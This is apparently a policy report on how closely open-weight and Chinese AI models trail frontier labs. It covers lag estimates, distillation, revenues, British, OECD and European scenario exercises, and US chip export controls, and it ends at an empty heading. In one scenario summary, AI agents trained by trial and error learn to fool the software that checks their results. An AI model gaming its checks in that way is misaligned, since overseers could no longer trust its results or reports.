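To measure the lag, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It allows for uncertainty by recalculating the index many times from random samples of the test results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older leader if it beats that leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is lenient, and the lag grows to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score outright. Dividing the eight-point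 gap by the frontier's improvement of 14 points a year gives seven months, so the six-month figure is probably the better guide to how long a follower takes to match a leader.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has reported longer lags. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, because several other open-weight models scored higher than DeepSeek's at the time. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matches GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese developer Z.ai in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

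The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier at cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it.

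AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have narrowed the gap. But the simulated networks had no defenders, and AISI tested only a few of them, so it treats that comparison as weaker evidence. It also warns that open-weight models may not repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on its own cyber index in October, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best follower. It is therefore not clear that the gap in cyber skills has kept narrowing.

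*How far behind is open-source AI?* by yaroslavvb gives one of the shorter estimates of the lag, calculating from the Artificial Analysis index that GLM-5.2 matched a model only 3.4 months older.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Test | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January–May 2026 | Index of over 50 tests | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests in five fields | About 8 months |
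| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall assessment | About 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

Cloutier and colleagues see a clear trend of open-weight models catching up with leading models faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, which began with large-scale training, reasoning and AI agents. They find that the time open-weight models took to match the first leading model of an era roughly halved from one era to the next. It took 8.5 months for an open-weight model to match the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they take as the start of the era of agents.

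Three eras are very few for a trend, and the result depends on which models and tests define each era. It also measures how long followers take to reach a fixed target. Leaders keep improving in the meantime, so the lag behind the current frontier may not have halved. Cloutier and colleagues are also cautious about the scores. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but their firm still prefers Fable for daily work.

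Most of these comparisons probably understate the lead. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones. Leading companies also wait months to release some models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate that Anthropic waited about 114 days before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, assuming that training ended in mid-February. If a leader waits four months to release a model, and a follower takes another four months to match it and releases its own model immediately, the follower is eight months behind rather than four.

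Not all followers publish their weights. Alibaba's best model in June scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2, but Alibaba did not release its weights. Companies also change their policies. Meta once championed open weights but then released Muse Spark without them, while Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models. The open-weight lag can therefore grow or shrink without any change in what followers can build.

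### How followers keep up

Companies with far less compute have stayed within months of the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how they keep up, given that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Companies with less compute can discover better methods themselves, learn the leaders' methods or train on the output of the leaders' models. Epoch AI doubts that they discover methods faster than the leaders, who can run more experiments and who developed the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

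**Published research.** Followers can often reconstruct an advance from limited public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's may have needed a tenth of o1's compute, although the figure for o1 is a guess. Just knowing that something works can persuade a follower to work on it.

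Leaders can read the same papers as followers, and they can study a follower's published model in detail. Followers still have to test what they learn and then train a new model, which may take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, and they could skip most of those experiments if copying gave them everything they needed.

**Staff moves.** Researchers who change jobs bring experience that can't be found in papers. Some have moved from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, for example. Researchers also move from followers to leaders, which pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for living costs, the American salaries are about twice as high. Nobody seems to have measured how much a follower gains from hiring,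 so the evidence for this channel consists mostly of examples.

**Training on a stronger model's outputs.** Of the three, distillation has the strongest evidence. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of output from its R1 model to train smaller models, one of which scored 73% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 80%. The smallest scored 29%, so a model can be too small to learn what the stronger model can do. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this and other cases that distillation lets a follower match a broad range of capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

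Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs without permission. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used for its smaller models. Axios reports in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios. Opus 4.8 came out only 19 days before GLM-5.2, which left little time to collect its outputs, train on them and test the result. The claim about GPT-5.5 is more plausible because that model had been out for almost eight weeks.

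Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, argues that distillation shortens the expensive final stage of turning a strong model into a nearly leading one. It considers this only part of the explanation for Chinese laboratories' progress, because they also have excellent researchers, substantial compute and strong models of their own. That seems right, since a follower needs a capable model to start from and usually has to run its own reinforcement learning to get good at reasoning.

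Much recent progress comes after a model's first release, through further training or more inference compute. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that this is why the leaders' advantage is shrinking. He relies on Epoch AI's measurements for the size of the gap, so his view supports an explanation of the short lag but isn't separate evidence that the lag is short.

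DeepSeek V4 Pro gives a rough idea of how much copying and efficient engineering help followers. It nearly matched GPT-5's score with about a seventh of the training compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, eight and a half months of general progress would account for a factor of about two. The remaining factor of three could come from distillation, DeepSeek's own research or an error in the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative. The time-lag formula predicts that a follower with a tenfold disadvantage in compute should be about 11 months behind. The observed lag of six to eight months corresponds to only a four- or fivefold disadvantage, so copying and efficient engineering seem to cancel about half of the leaders' advantage in compute.

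Leading developers can make copying harder by restricting access. Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2, a version of Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, mainly to organisations it has verified. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. These limits are meant to prevent misuse, but they also keep rivals from collecting these models' outputs. Sequoia Capital expects stricter enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive, but not to end it.

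### What leaders and followers can spend

The companies differ much more in revenue than in test scores. Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, while Anthropic took in $1.16 billion in the first half of that year. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022, but Anthropic's has grown much faster. The Anthropic figures are interim results, which companies do not normally have audited. In an outside estimate, Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August, close to the rate that its third-quarter results imply.

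A follower can make up for low revenue by raising money. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by July investors valued it at $65 billion, over 600 times its 2025 revenue. If it could sell new shares worth a tenth of that, it would raise $6.5 billion, slightly more than Anthropic spent on development compute in the first half of 2026. A sale that large might push the share price down, and a Chinese company may be unable to buy the chips even if it has the money.

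Leaders have also drawn on outside money. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that large technology companies backed all the most advanced developers, including OpenAI, with $10 billion from Microsoft, and Anthropic, with an investment from Alphabet. Anthropic's customers now pay for a growing part of its development, while Z.ai depends on investors' expectations. If investors lost confidence in AI, followers like Z.ai would probably have to cut their spending before the leaders did.

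Followers win customers mainly on price. On tasks that both models solved reliably, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for others, now processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled in late March. But heavy use of a follower's model doesn't guarantee enough revenue to fund its next one, because low prices reduce the revenue per token and whoever runs an open-weight model may pay its developer nothing.

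### What a longer lag or an exit would show

When frontier models improve more slowly, followers lag by more time even if the capability gap stays the same, so a longer lag alone doesn't show that the leaders are further ahead in capability. If the capability gap also widens, either the leaders are outspending the followers by more or copying has become harder. A sudden change just after leaders restrict access would suggest that copying has become harder, while a gradual change alongside a growing difference in budgets would suggest that spending is the cause.

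The departure of one large developer would be harder to interpret. The developer might have chosen poor methods, lost its researchers or decided to buy a rival's model. Even a cancelled model may not show that a developer is leaving the market. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, its largest open-weight model, in favour of a closed one, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark. Two months later, Muse Spark was less than seven points behind the leader.

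Several companies leaving within a short time would be stronger evidence that costs had outgrown demand, particularly if the remaining companies became more profitable. In the entry model, raising the fixed cost from 1 to 4 causes five of nine firms to leave. Each remaining firm then earns four times as much, but needs all of it to pay for its next model. If companies left while prices and profits were falling, a price war would be the more likely cause. High profits at one company are much weaker evidence, because Anthropic's margin rose sharply while at least eight rivals stayed within a year of the frontier.

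## Scenario exercises and simulation games

By late 2026 several developers were still within a year of the leader. Market data can't show whether that would last if progress became much harder later in the decade, so governments and research groups have written scenarios about it. The scenarios differ on who would be in control. The UK government's scenarios have more competition when progress is slow than when it is fast. A European think tank describes some slow futures with more competition and others with less, and the OECD leaves the question open.

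### Five British scenarios

The Government Office for Science built its 2026 scenarios from six uncertainties: capability, distribution, security, adoption, worker displacement, and global cooperation. It scored every scenario from 1 to 5 on each. Even a capability score of 1 means slow progress rather than a stall, with systems substantially better than those of 2026.

The Office devised the method in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. The team began with five uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which makes 32 combinations. They checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that didn't make sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition keeps this framework, treats worker displacement as a sixth uncertainty, and rewrites all the scenarios with newer evidence.

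The distribution score covers who develops frontier models and who can use them. A score of 1 means that a few companies and countries monopolise development, closed models far outperform open-weight ones, and high costs limit public access. A score of 5 means that many companies and countries compete, open and closed models perform about equally well, and everyone can afford the best systems.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Who leads in 2030 |
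|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | The US, narrowly, with China gaining |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | US, European and Chinese companies in close competition |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | Several US companies |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | Two US companies |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | A partnership between the US government and leading US companies |

An annex gives the Slow Burn scenario a 2 for distribution, but the scenario's own text and chart give it a 3. With either score, none of the scenarios in the set describes a future in which slow progress leaves a few companies in full control.

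### Slow progress with more competition

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because compute is scarce, current model designs reach their limits, and developers can't get enough good data on specialised work. AI companies' share prices fall sharply in the same year. Credit and business investment shrink, and many start-ups collapse.

The crash has mixed effects on concentration. It leaves fewer developers, and the largest technology companies are among the survivors. But the survivors focus on infrastructure and on turning existing models into products, so trailing companies have less new progress to match. Companies compete mainly on price, and open-weight models close some of the gap with closed ones. China gains ground because it has more energy and manufacturing capacity than any rival.

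In Open Frontier, AI reaches the same level of capability through different events. A geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains after 2028 and makes compute scarce. Closed models still lead in advanced research, but most businesses don't need them and compute shortages limit their use. Businesses turn to open-weight models that are cheaper and need less compute. Investors then lower their valuations of the leading developers, which triggers a wider market decline. By 2030, companies from the US, Europe and China share the AI market, and Chinese systems are the usual choice outside the US and Europe.

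These stories add reasons why the leaders' spending advantage might stop growing or matter less, which a slowdown alone would not explain. In Slow Burn, the leaders lose investors and become less interested in larger models, so they may stop increasing that advantage. In Open Frontier, customers have little use for the extra performance that the leaders' money buys. Either change could let followers catch up.

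Open Frontier explains why customers would leave the leaders, but is less convincing about who pays for the next open-weight model. Low prices bring in little revenue and a shortage of compute hurts followers as well as leaders, yet the scenario doesn't explain how so many competitors could afford to stay near the frontier.

The Office's own evidence supports a more cautious view than the scenario. The Office notes that slower progress may shorten the lag of open-weight models, but that the lag also shortened while progress was fast. In other markets, start-ups have not always caught up with large companies. The Office also points out that a six-month lag matters less when the frontier moves slowly, because the capability gap shrinks even if copying takes just as long.

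Its evidence suggests that very high hardware and data costs may leave frontier development to large technology companies, but that constraints severe enough to stall progress could let open-weight developers catch up. On this reasoning, who gains depends mostly on how severe the constraint is. If development became very expensive but the leaders kept advancing, the market would be more likely to concentrate.

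### Costly progress with fewer developers

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios also involve rising difficulty, although AI is much more capable in them. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does. It also automates a large part of AI research, but with diminishing returns, because developers run short of compute and good data. These two scenarios fit the premise of this report, that AI keeps improving but becomes harder to develop, at least as well as the two slow scenarios do.

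In Transformation Economy, only two US companies have enough money and compute for the leading training runs. They also own large private datasets and control many of the channels through which AI reaches customers. Some rivals have lost their customers and collapsed, while others have retreated to niche products. Open-weight models trail the frontier by around 18 months. If the Epoch index kept rising by 14 points a year, that lag would equal about 21 points, compared with a gap of eight points in early 2026.

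AI is nevertheless affordable for most purposes in this scenario, and most businesses use it, so the low distribution score mainly reflects concentrated control over development. A government that looked only at prices and the number of users would miss how few companies it depended on.

Augmented Growth has almost the same technology and the same diminishing returns, but several US companies remain at the frontier and open-weight models have narrowed the gap. The Office doesn't attribute this difference to the cost of development. It chose two different market structures for the same level of difficulty, which implies that difficulty alone doesn't determine which companies stay in the market.

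In Take-Off, by contrast, AI speeds up its own development and progress becomes easier. Control is still concentrated, because the US government brings the leading companies into a partnership and takes exclusive access to the best systems. Close allies get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that, about six months behind the frontier.

That lag is close to the lag of open-weight models in 2026, but it would matter much more in Take-Off, where AI compresses decades of scientific discovery into a few years. The partnership also directs millions of AI workers, which extend its lead. Power can therefore be extremely concentrated even when the time lag is short.

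### What the British revision left out

The earlier edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), included a scenario called AI Disappoints. It scored 1 for capability and 1 for access, meaning that progress was slow and few people controlled or could use the best systems. Its successor, Slow Burn, has a higher access score because the Office reasoned that developers would focus on products and that businesses can easily adapt open-weight models to particular uses.

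The revision also removed the opposite combination, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which had scored 5 on both measures because developers released highly capable models openly. The Office merged that scenario's themes into Take-Off, which scores 2 for distribution. The 2026 set therefore links slow progress with wider distribution more closely than the 2023 set did. This pattern comes from which scenarios the Office chose to include, and the Office doesn't present it as a finding.

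The Office also moved "constraints", such as shortages of compute and data, from the uncertainty about ownership to the one about capability, explaining that they relate more directly to capability. That is reasonable, since a developer with too few chips can't train a larger model, but the same shortage also affects how many developers can train one.

The new arrangement lists constraints under capability, which can hide their effect on distribution. In Open Frontier, a shortage of compute helps to explain the capability score of 1, but the same shortage would also tend to lower the distribution score, which is 5. A reader can easily accept both scores without asking how dozens of developers obtained scarce chips. Transformation Economy still makes the link, attributing concentration partly to the need for capital and compute.

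Officials can narrow the choice of scenarios further when they use them. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set for its own planning, it assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That made sense for a department mainly interested in how to deploy advanced AI, but it meant the exercise did not test health policy against a crash in AI investment or a move to Chinese open-weight suppliers.

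### The OECD's four rates of progress

Hobbs and colleagues consider only how capable AI becomes. They used published research, expert interviews and extrapolations of past trends to define four classes of future, from a stall to an acceleration, and regard all four as plausible. The experts had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress to 2030.

Progress Slows is the scenario class closest to one in which AI becomes harder to develop. The paper rates AI on nine abilities, with 5 meaning roughly human level. In this scenario, AI gains about one level by 2030 in language, social interaction, problem solving, and the ability to monitor its own reasoning. It gains less than a level in creativity, memory, vision, and the two abilities related to physical work.

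The effects also vary widely across tasks. The length of task that AI can complete by mid-2030 is more than a month for advanced science questions, 17 days for mathematics, two days for software and only one hour for finding something on real websites. One company could therefore be far ahead in research tools while many companies offer equally good office assistants.

The software figure is already out of date. METR's rough figure of 17 hours for April 2026 exceeds two eight-hour working days. If the paper means 24-hour days, METR's trend would reach 48 hours by about the end of 2026. Either way, leading systems seem to have reached in about a year a level that the slow scenario put in 2030. The comparison does not cover websites or robots, where progress may have been slower.

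Hobbs and colleagues treat the concentration of money, compute and talent in a few companies as a possible cause of faster or slower progress. Large companies can combine resources, while a wider range of developers may try more ideas. They don't say which effect is stronger, and Progress Slows doesn't specify who leads in 2030.

Different causes of a slowdown could lead to quite different markets. Disappointing returns from larger models would discourage the leaders' investors and help followers, while a shortage of energy, infrastructure or data would help companies that already control the supply. The paper also allows for slow technical progress while investment stays high, in which case the leaders could keep their advantage.

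### Gradual futures from a European think tank

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios, each with two endings. The two main variables are pace (whether automated research makes AI progress fast or progress stays gradual) and concentration (whether one actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced systems).

To build its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) began with 25 factors and kept nine, each phrased as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a single developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. The answers can combine in 512 ways. CFG discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten typical futures. It finalized the content in April 2025.

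Some of the omissions affect what readers can conclude. CFG left shortages of data or chips out of its nine factors because it saw them mainly as obstacles to automating research. That choice, like the British revision, plays down their separate effect on who can afford to compete. CFG also ruled out an AI arms race between the US and China unless AI had automated much of the research.

CFG also left out futures in which developers publish the weights of very powerful models and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, not because it considered such futures unlikely. Openness therefore leads to harm in its scenarios partly because of which futures CFG chose to include.

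AI progresses gradually in two of the five scenarios, Plateau and Big AI. Both follow fictional companies, including FrontierAI (the leading developer) and OmniAI (which initially publishes its models' weights).

| Scenario and ending | What happens to progress | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau: A bright winter | The largest training run brings only modest gains | A few large companies survive, but most people can use AI |
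| Plateau: Decentralised mayhem | The run succeeds, and a rival matches it in four months | Many people, including criminals, until governments intervene |
| Big AI: The agent economy | AI agents improve steadily with more compute | A few US companies, with competition from Europe |
| Big AI: Silicon blackmail | Leading companies put products ahead of capability | Five US companies |

In Plateau, developers run out of good training data by 2026. They try to train AI agents by trial and error, using software to check the results, but the agents learn to fool the checks. Investors lose interest in ever-larger data centres. In 2027 FrontierAI makes a last attempt with five times as much compute as any public model had used.

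In *A bright winter*, the attempt fails. AI shares fall, and many start-ups close or become consultancies. Only companies with large market shares and strong infrastructure come through safely. Small models run on phones and laptops, and existing open-weight models keep prices low. Development becomes more concentrated while use spreads, so the outcome would look bad for newcomers but good for consumers.

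In "Decentralised mayhem", the expensive run works, so AI continues to improve, though at a much higher cost. FrontierAI keeps its advantage only briefly because rivals hire its researchers and learn its methods. OmniAI publishes a comparable model four months later. Then a group of researchers removes the model's safeguards, and criminals use the altered versions for a wave of cyberattacks.

Governments respond by banning open publication of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Small businesses have to buy protection from companies that sell closed models. The leader's spending didn't keep rivals out, but the harm from easy copying gives closed developers a profitable new market. Followers may therefore lose commercially even if they catch up technically.

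Big AI assumes that more compute reliably makes agents more useful. Training costs billions, and the leading US companies also have cloud services, data and popular products they can use to sell their models. Researchers who change jobs spread methods among these companies, but that doesn't help a newcomer without chips or customers.

The two endings differ mainly because of what governments do. In *The agent economy*, the US effectively bans the open release of the largest models. Europe requires open weights for any model developed with public money, and its leading company trains a competitive model on a new European computing cluster. Slightly weaker open systems remain available to customers who don't want to depend on US companies.

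In Silicon blackmail, the US also stops cloud providers from hosting large training runs for open-weight models and claims the rule applies abroad. It backs the rule by threatening to restrict chip exports further. Europe has few alternatives when US companies threaten to leave. Training is expensive in both endings, but access to computing capacity outside US control determines whether Europe can compete.

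Silicon blackmail also reverses the usual argument that difficulty leads to concentration. According to rumours in the story, the five companies quietly agree not to compete in each other's markets. They then put more effort into keeping users and making money than into improving capability. Progress slows partly because competition has weakened, but someone who saw only the slowdown might attribute it entirely to technical limits.

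Events since April 2025 have fitted Big AI better than Plateau. In Plateau, capability levels off by late 2026 and investors withdraw, but the Epoch index kept rising by about 14 points a year and annual capital spending on AI approached $1 trillion. These facts undermine Plateau's timing more than its mechanism, because the shortage of data may still come later.

Big AI has been right about some companies and wrong about others. In the story, OmniAI stops publishing its best models, much as Meta released Muse Spark without its weights in April 2026. But the story puts Chinese developers more than a year behind by early 2027, and in June 2026 four of them were only about seven to ten months behind the leader. Export controls and high costs had not yet produced as large a lag as CFG imagined.

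### Games with human players

In a simulation game, people decide what each company and government does, and their reactions may surprise the designers, whereas a written scenario fixes those decisions in advance. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, participants play governments and AI companies.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In these games, races to develop AI were destabilising, and players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. The paper also stresses cybersecurity, which matters when development is expensive because a rival that steals the leading developer's model avoids most of the cost.

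Such games are better evidence about bargaining than about economics. Facilitators decide what each investment achieves, so the cost of progress is assumed. Players risk no real money, so they may gamble more readily than a company's directors would. Forty-three games can reveal tactics that a single author would not have thought of, but they don't show how often real leaders would use them.

A game could examine rising difficulty more directly by giving some groups a constant price for each advance and others a price that triples every round. If players who faced rising prices merged, stole models or asked governments for money more often, that would suggest how organisations might respond to rising prices, but not whether real prices will rise that fast.

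### What scenarios can and can't establish

Scenario writers choose futures for their variety and usefulness, so the number of scenarios of a given kind doesn't indicate how likely that kind of future is. Two of the five British scenarios have slow progress, but that doesn't mean slow progress has a 40% probability. The experts could have chosen three if they had wanted more detail about slow progress.

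Agreement between exercises is also weaker evidence than it seems. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, was among the outside experts who reviewed or advised on the 2026 British scenarios. In both documents, continued progress means AI can do professional tasks that take a person about a month. CFG chose its method before the British scenarios appeared but cited their publication as support for that choice. Because these groups share contacts, sources and methods, they may also make the same mistakes.

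Dates are a common weakness of these exercises. In the British scenarios with continued progress, AI completes month-long software tasks by 2030. If METR's trend held, AI would complete them about half the time by mid-2027. The Office did not simply extend this trend, and warns that it covers structured work such as programming. Still, a ministry that treated 2030 as the expected date could prepare too late. The slowdowns in Slow Burn and Open Frontier begin after 2028, so events in 2026 could not confirm or refute them.

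Scenarios are useful for finding the assumptions a plan depends on. The Office suggests questioning the belief that big technology companies will always catch up quickly when a competitor gets ahead. That belief seemed safe in 2026, when the lead changed hands every few weeks. It would fail if the leader kept its best model private and used it to speed up research, or if only one company could still pay for the next training run.

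For example, a government might consider a ten-year contract with a single supplier of AI services. Under Open Frontier, the contract would be a poor bargain because prices fall and good alternatives multiply. Under Transformation Economy, it might guarantee access to one of only two leading suppliers, but it would also deepen the government's dependence on that company. The right to switch suppliers, with data in a form another system can use, would have some value in either scenario. Officials can conclude this without knowing which scenario is more likely, but they would need to estimate the probabilities to decide how much to pay for that right.

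## Strategic analysis of national competition and chip controls

Governments can't wait to see which scenario comes true before they decide whether to restrict chip sales or pay for an AI industry of their own. Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, have proposed a way to plan under this uncertainty. Their article in *Foreign Affairs*, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), sorts possible futures by three questions:

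- Will AI reach superintelligence, meaning a system that far outpaces people and improves itself, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", with great strengths in some areas and lasting weaknesses in others?
- Can rivals copy a breakthrough easily, or is catching up slow and costly?
- Is China racing for the frontier, or concentrating on using AI and imitating American advances later?

Two possible answers to each question give eight combinations, which they call worlds.

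### The four worlds where copying is costly

Rivals can easily copy a frontier model if they can steal its weights, distil it or train well on older chips, but copying is hard if the model depends on hardware, data, talent and experience that take years to assemble. An advance that is expensive to develop can still be cheap to copy, so rising difficulty alone doesn't determine which of the four worlds below the US is in.

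| World | AI progress | China | Main US policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Racing | Possible emergency programme, the tightest enforceable export controls, talks with China on keeping AI under control |
| Two | Superintelligence | Not racing | Protect the lead, slow development if safety work falls behind, give allies selective access |
| Five | Bounded | Racing | Steady research funding, long-term industrial policy, rapid adoption at home and abroad |
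| Six | Bounded | Not racing | Use the lead for medicine, education and industry, and spread safe systems to partners |

In World One, the US might need a programme like the Manhattan Project. The government would have to choose between a single project, which is easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which may get results sooner. Sullivan and Feldman also consider an agreement in which both countries limit development until safety work catches up. They expect it to be fragile because each side could gain by breaking it and neither could easily verify that the other was complying.

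In World Two, the US needs no emergency programme. It would guard its model weights, chips and key staff, and stop Chinese buyers from acquiring the intellectual property of failed American AI companies. The last policy would matter more if rising costs forced companies out of the market. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing immediately if the US reaches superintelligence, so the US lead might not last.

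Sullivan and Feldman's World Five most closely matches AI that keeps improving at a rising cost. They describe a long, hard contest in which research still needs support, though not at emergency levels. The US would restrict chip exports to slow China while trying not to obstruct its companies' sales to other countries. A cheap model already built into a country's businesses could win customers from a better one that arrives later.

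In World Six, the US has a comfortable lead, so it can be selective about which systems it spreads. China concentrates on applications and on making cheap versions of American advances.

In the other four worlds, where copying is easy, chip controls lose much of their value. Investors hesitate to fund advances that rivals will soon copy, and countries compete more over whose systems other countries adopt. If progress is also bounded and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman suggest publishing or widely licensing safe versions of key American systems.

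They recommend choosing the most likely world as a base case, then checking how a policy would perform in the others and whether the government could reverse it. An emergency programme fits only one of the four worlds in the table, while protecting model weights is useful in at least three. In late 2026, copying is somewhere between easy and hard. The leading Chinese developers were about seven to ten months behind in June. That gap is too long for copying to be easy, but short for companies with so little compute.

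### What chip controls can hold back

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending a product abroad. Since October 2022 the US has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In the time-lag formula, such controls raise R, the ratio of the leader's resources to the follower's.

Chip controls work best when chips are the scarce input. If the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year and chip performance stays the same, a stock of smuggled chips large enough for one run today will provide only a fifth of what a run needs next year. Rising compute requirements therefore make it harder to keep up by smuggling, even if enforcement doesn't improve.

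If electricity became the main limit on American developers, Chinese developers could keep expanding for as long as they could get chips, because China has abundant, cheap energy. Chip controls would then protect the US by limiting China's ability to use that advantage. If good training data ran short everywhere, extra chips would help neither side much, so controls would achieve little.

Controls do even less to restrict ideas. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers. But those researchers still need chips to test their ideas. In the model of research that Tadepalli used for Anthropic, a laboratory with staff equal to a rival's but an eleventh of the research compute improves its software about a third as fast, if it learns nothing from others.

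If the main problem is copying, securing model weights and checking who uses a model are more relevant protections than chip controls. Chip controls don't stop a company from collecting a rival's outputs, although the company needs some compute to train on them.

### The case for tighter controls

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argues for stricter limits. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has accused several of copying its models, so it has a commercial interest in holding them back. The paper describes two possible futures. In the first, the US closes the gaps in its controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains more than the US because it adopts AI faster.

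Anthropic's main evidence is China's shortage of chips. It cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that stricter controls would leave the US with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

The gap is smaller by other measures. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas projected that the US would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. These counts understate the American advantage because US chips are more powerful. Segal reports that in May 2025 the US had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15%.

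The table puts these ratios into the time-lag formula. It assumes that both countries devote the same share of their compute to their best model, use equally good methods and don't copy each other.

| Estimate of the US advantage | Ratio | Lag if effective compute grows 12-fold a year | Lag if it grows 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, end of 2025 | 3 | 5–6 months | 1 year |
| Performance of AI clusters, May 2025 | 5 | 8 months | 1.5 years |
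| Compute under stricter controls | 11 | 12 months | 2.2 years |

At the recent pace of progress, an 11-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of about 12 months, the lower end of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead, the upper end, would require a 144-fold advantage or much slower progress. Anthropic argues that a lead in compute also produces better algorithms, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments. But even if American methods were three times as efficient, the lead would grow only to about 17 months. The upper end therefore seems optimistic unless development becomes considerably harder.

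The chip counts are uncertain. Harithas's total includes 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025 and leaves out smuggled ones. But AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) cites testimony from the US commerce secretary that Huawei would make only 200,000 in 2025. Much of the difference could come from a shell company that illegally obtained over two million chips for Huawei from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If so, Huawei's past supply is weak evidence of how many chips China can make itself.

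Harithas also warns against relying on national chip totals, because China needs only one laboratory with enough chips to compete. He thinks China could already match the 100,000-chip cluster that xAI built in Memphis, and could perhaps keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips. Controls could therefore limit how many Chinese companies compete near the frontier without keeping the best one far behind.

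Anthropic also argues that a close race is less safe, because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. But a lead over China would remove only part of this pressure, because the leading American companies are also competing closely with one another.

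### The case for looser controls

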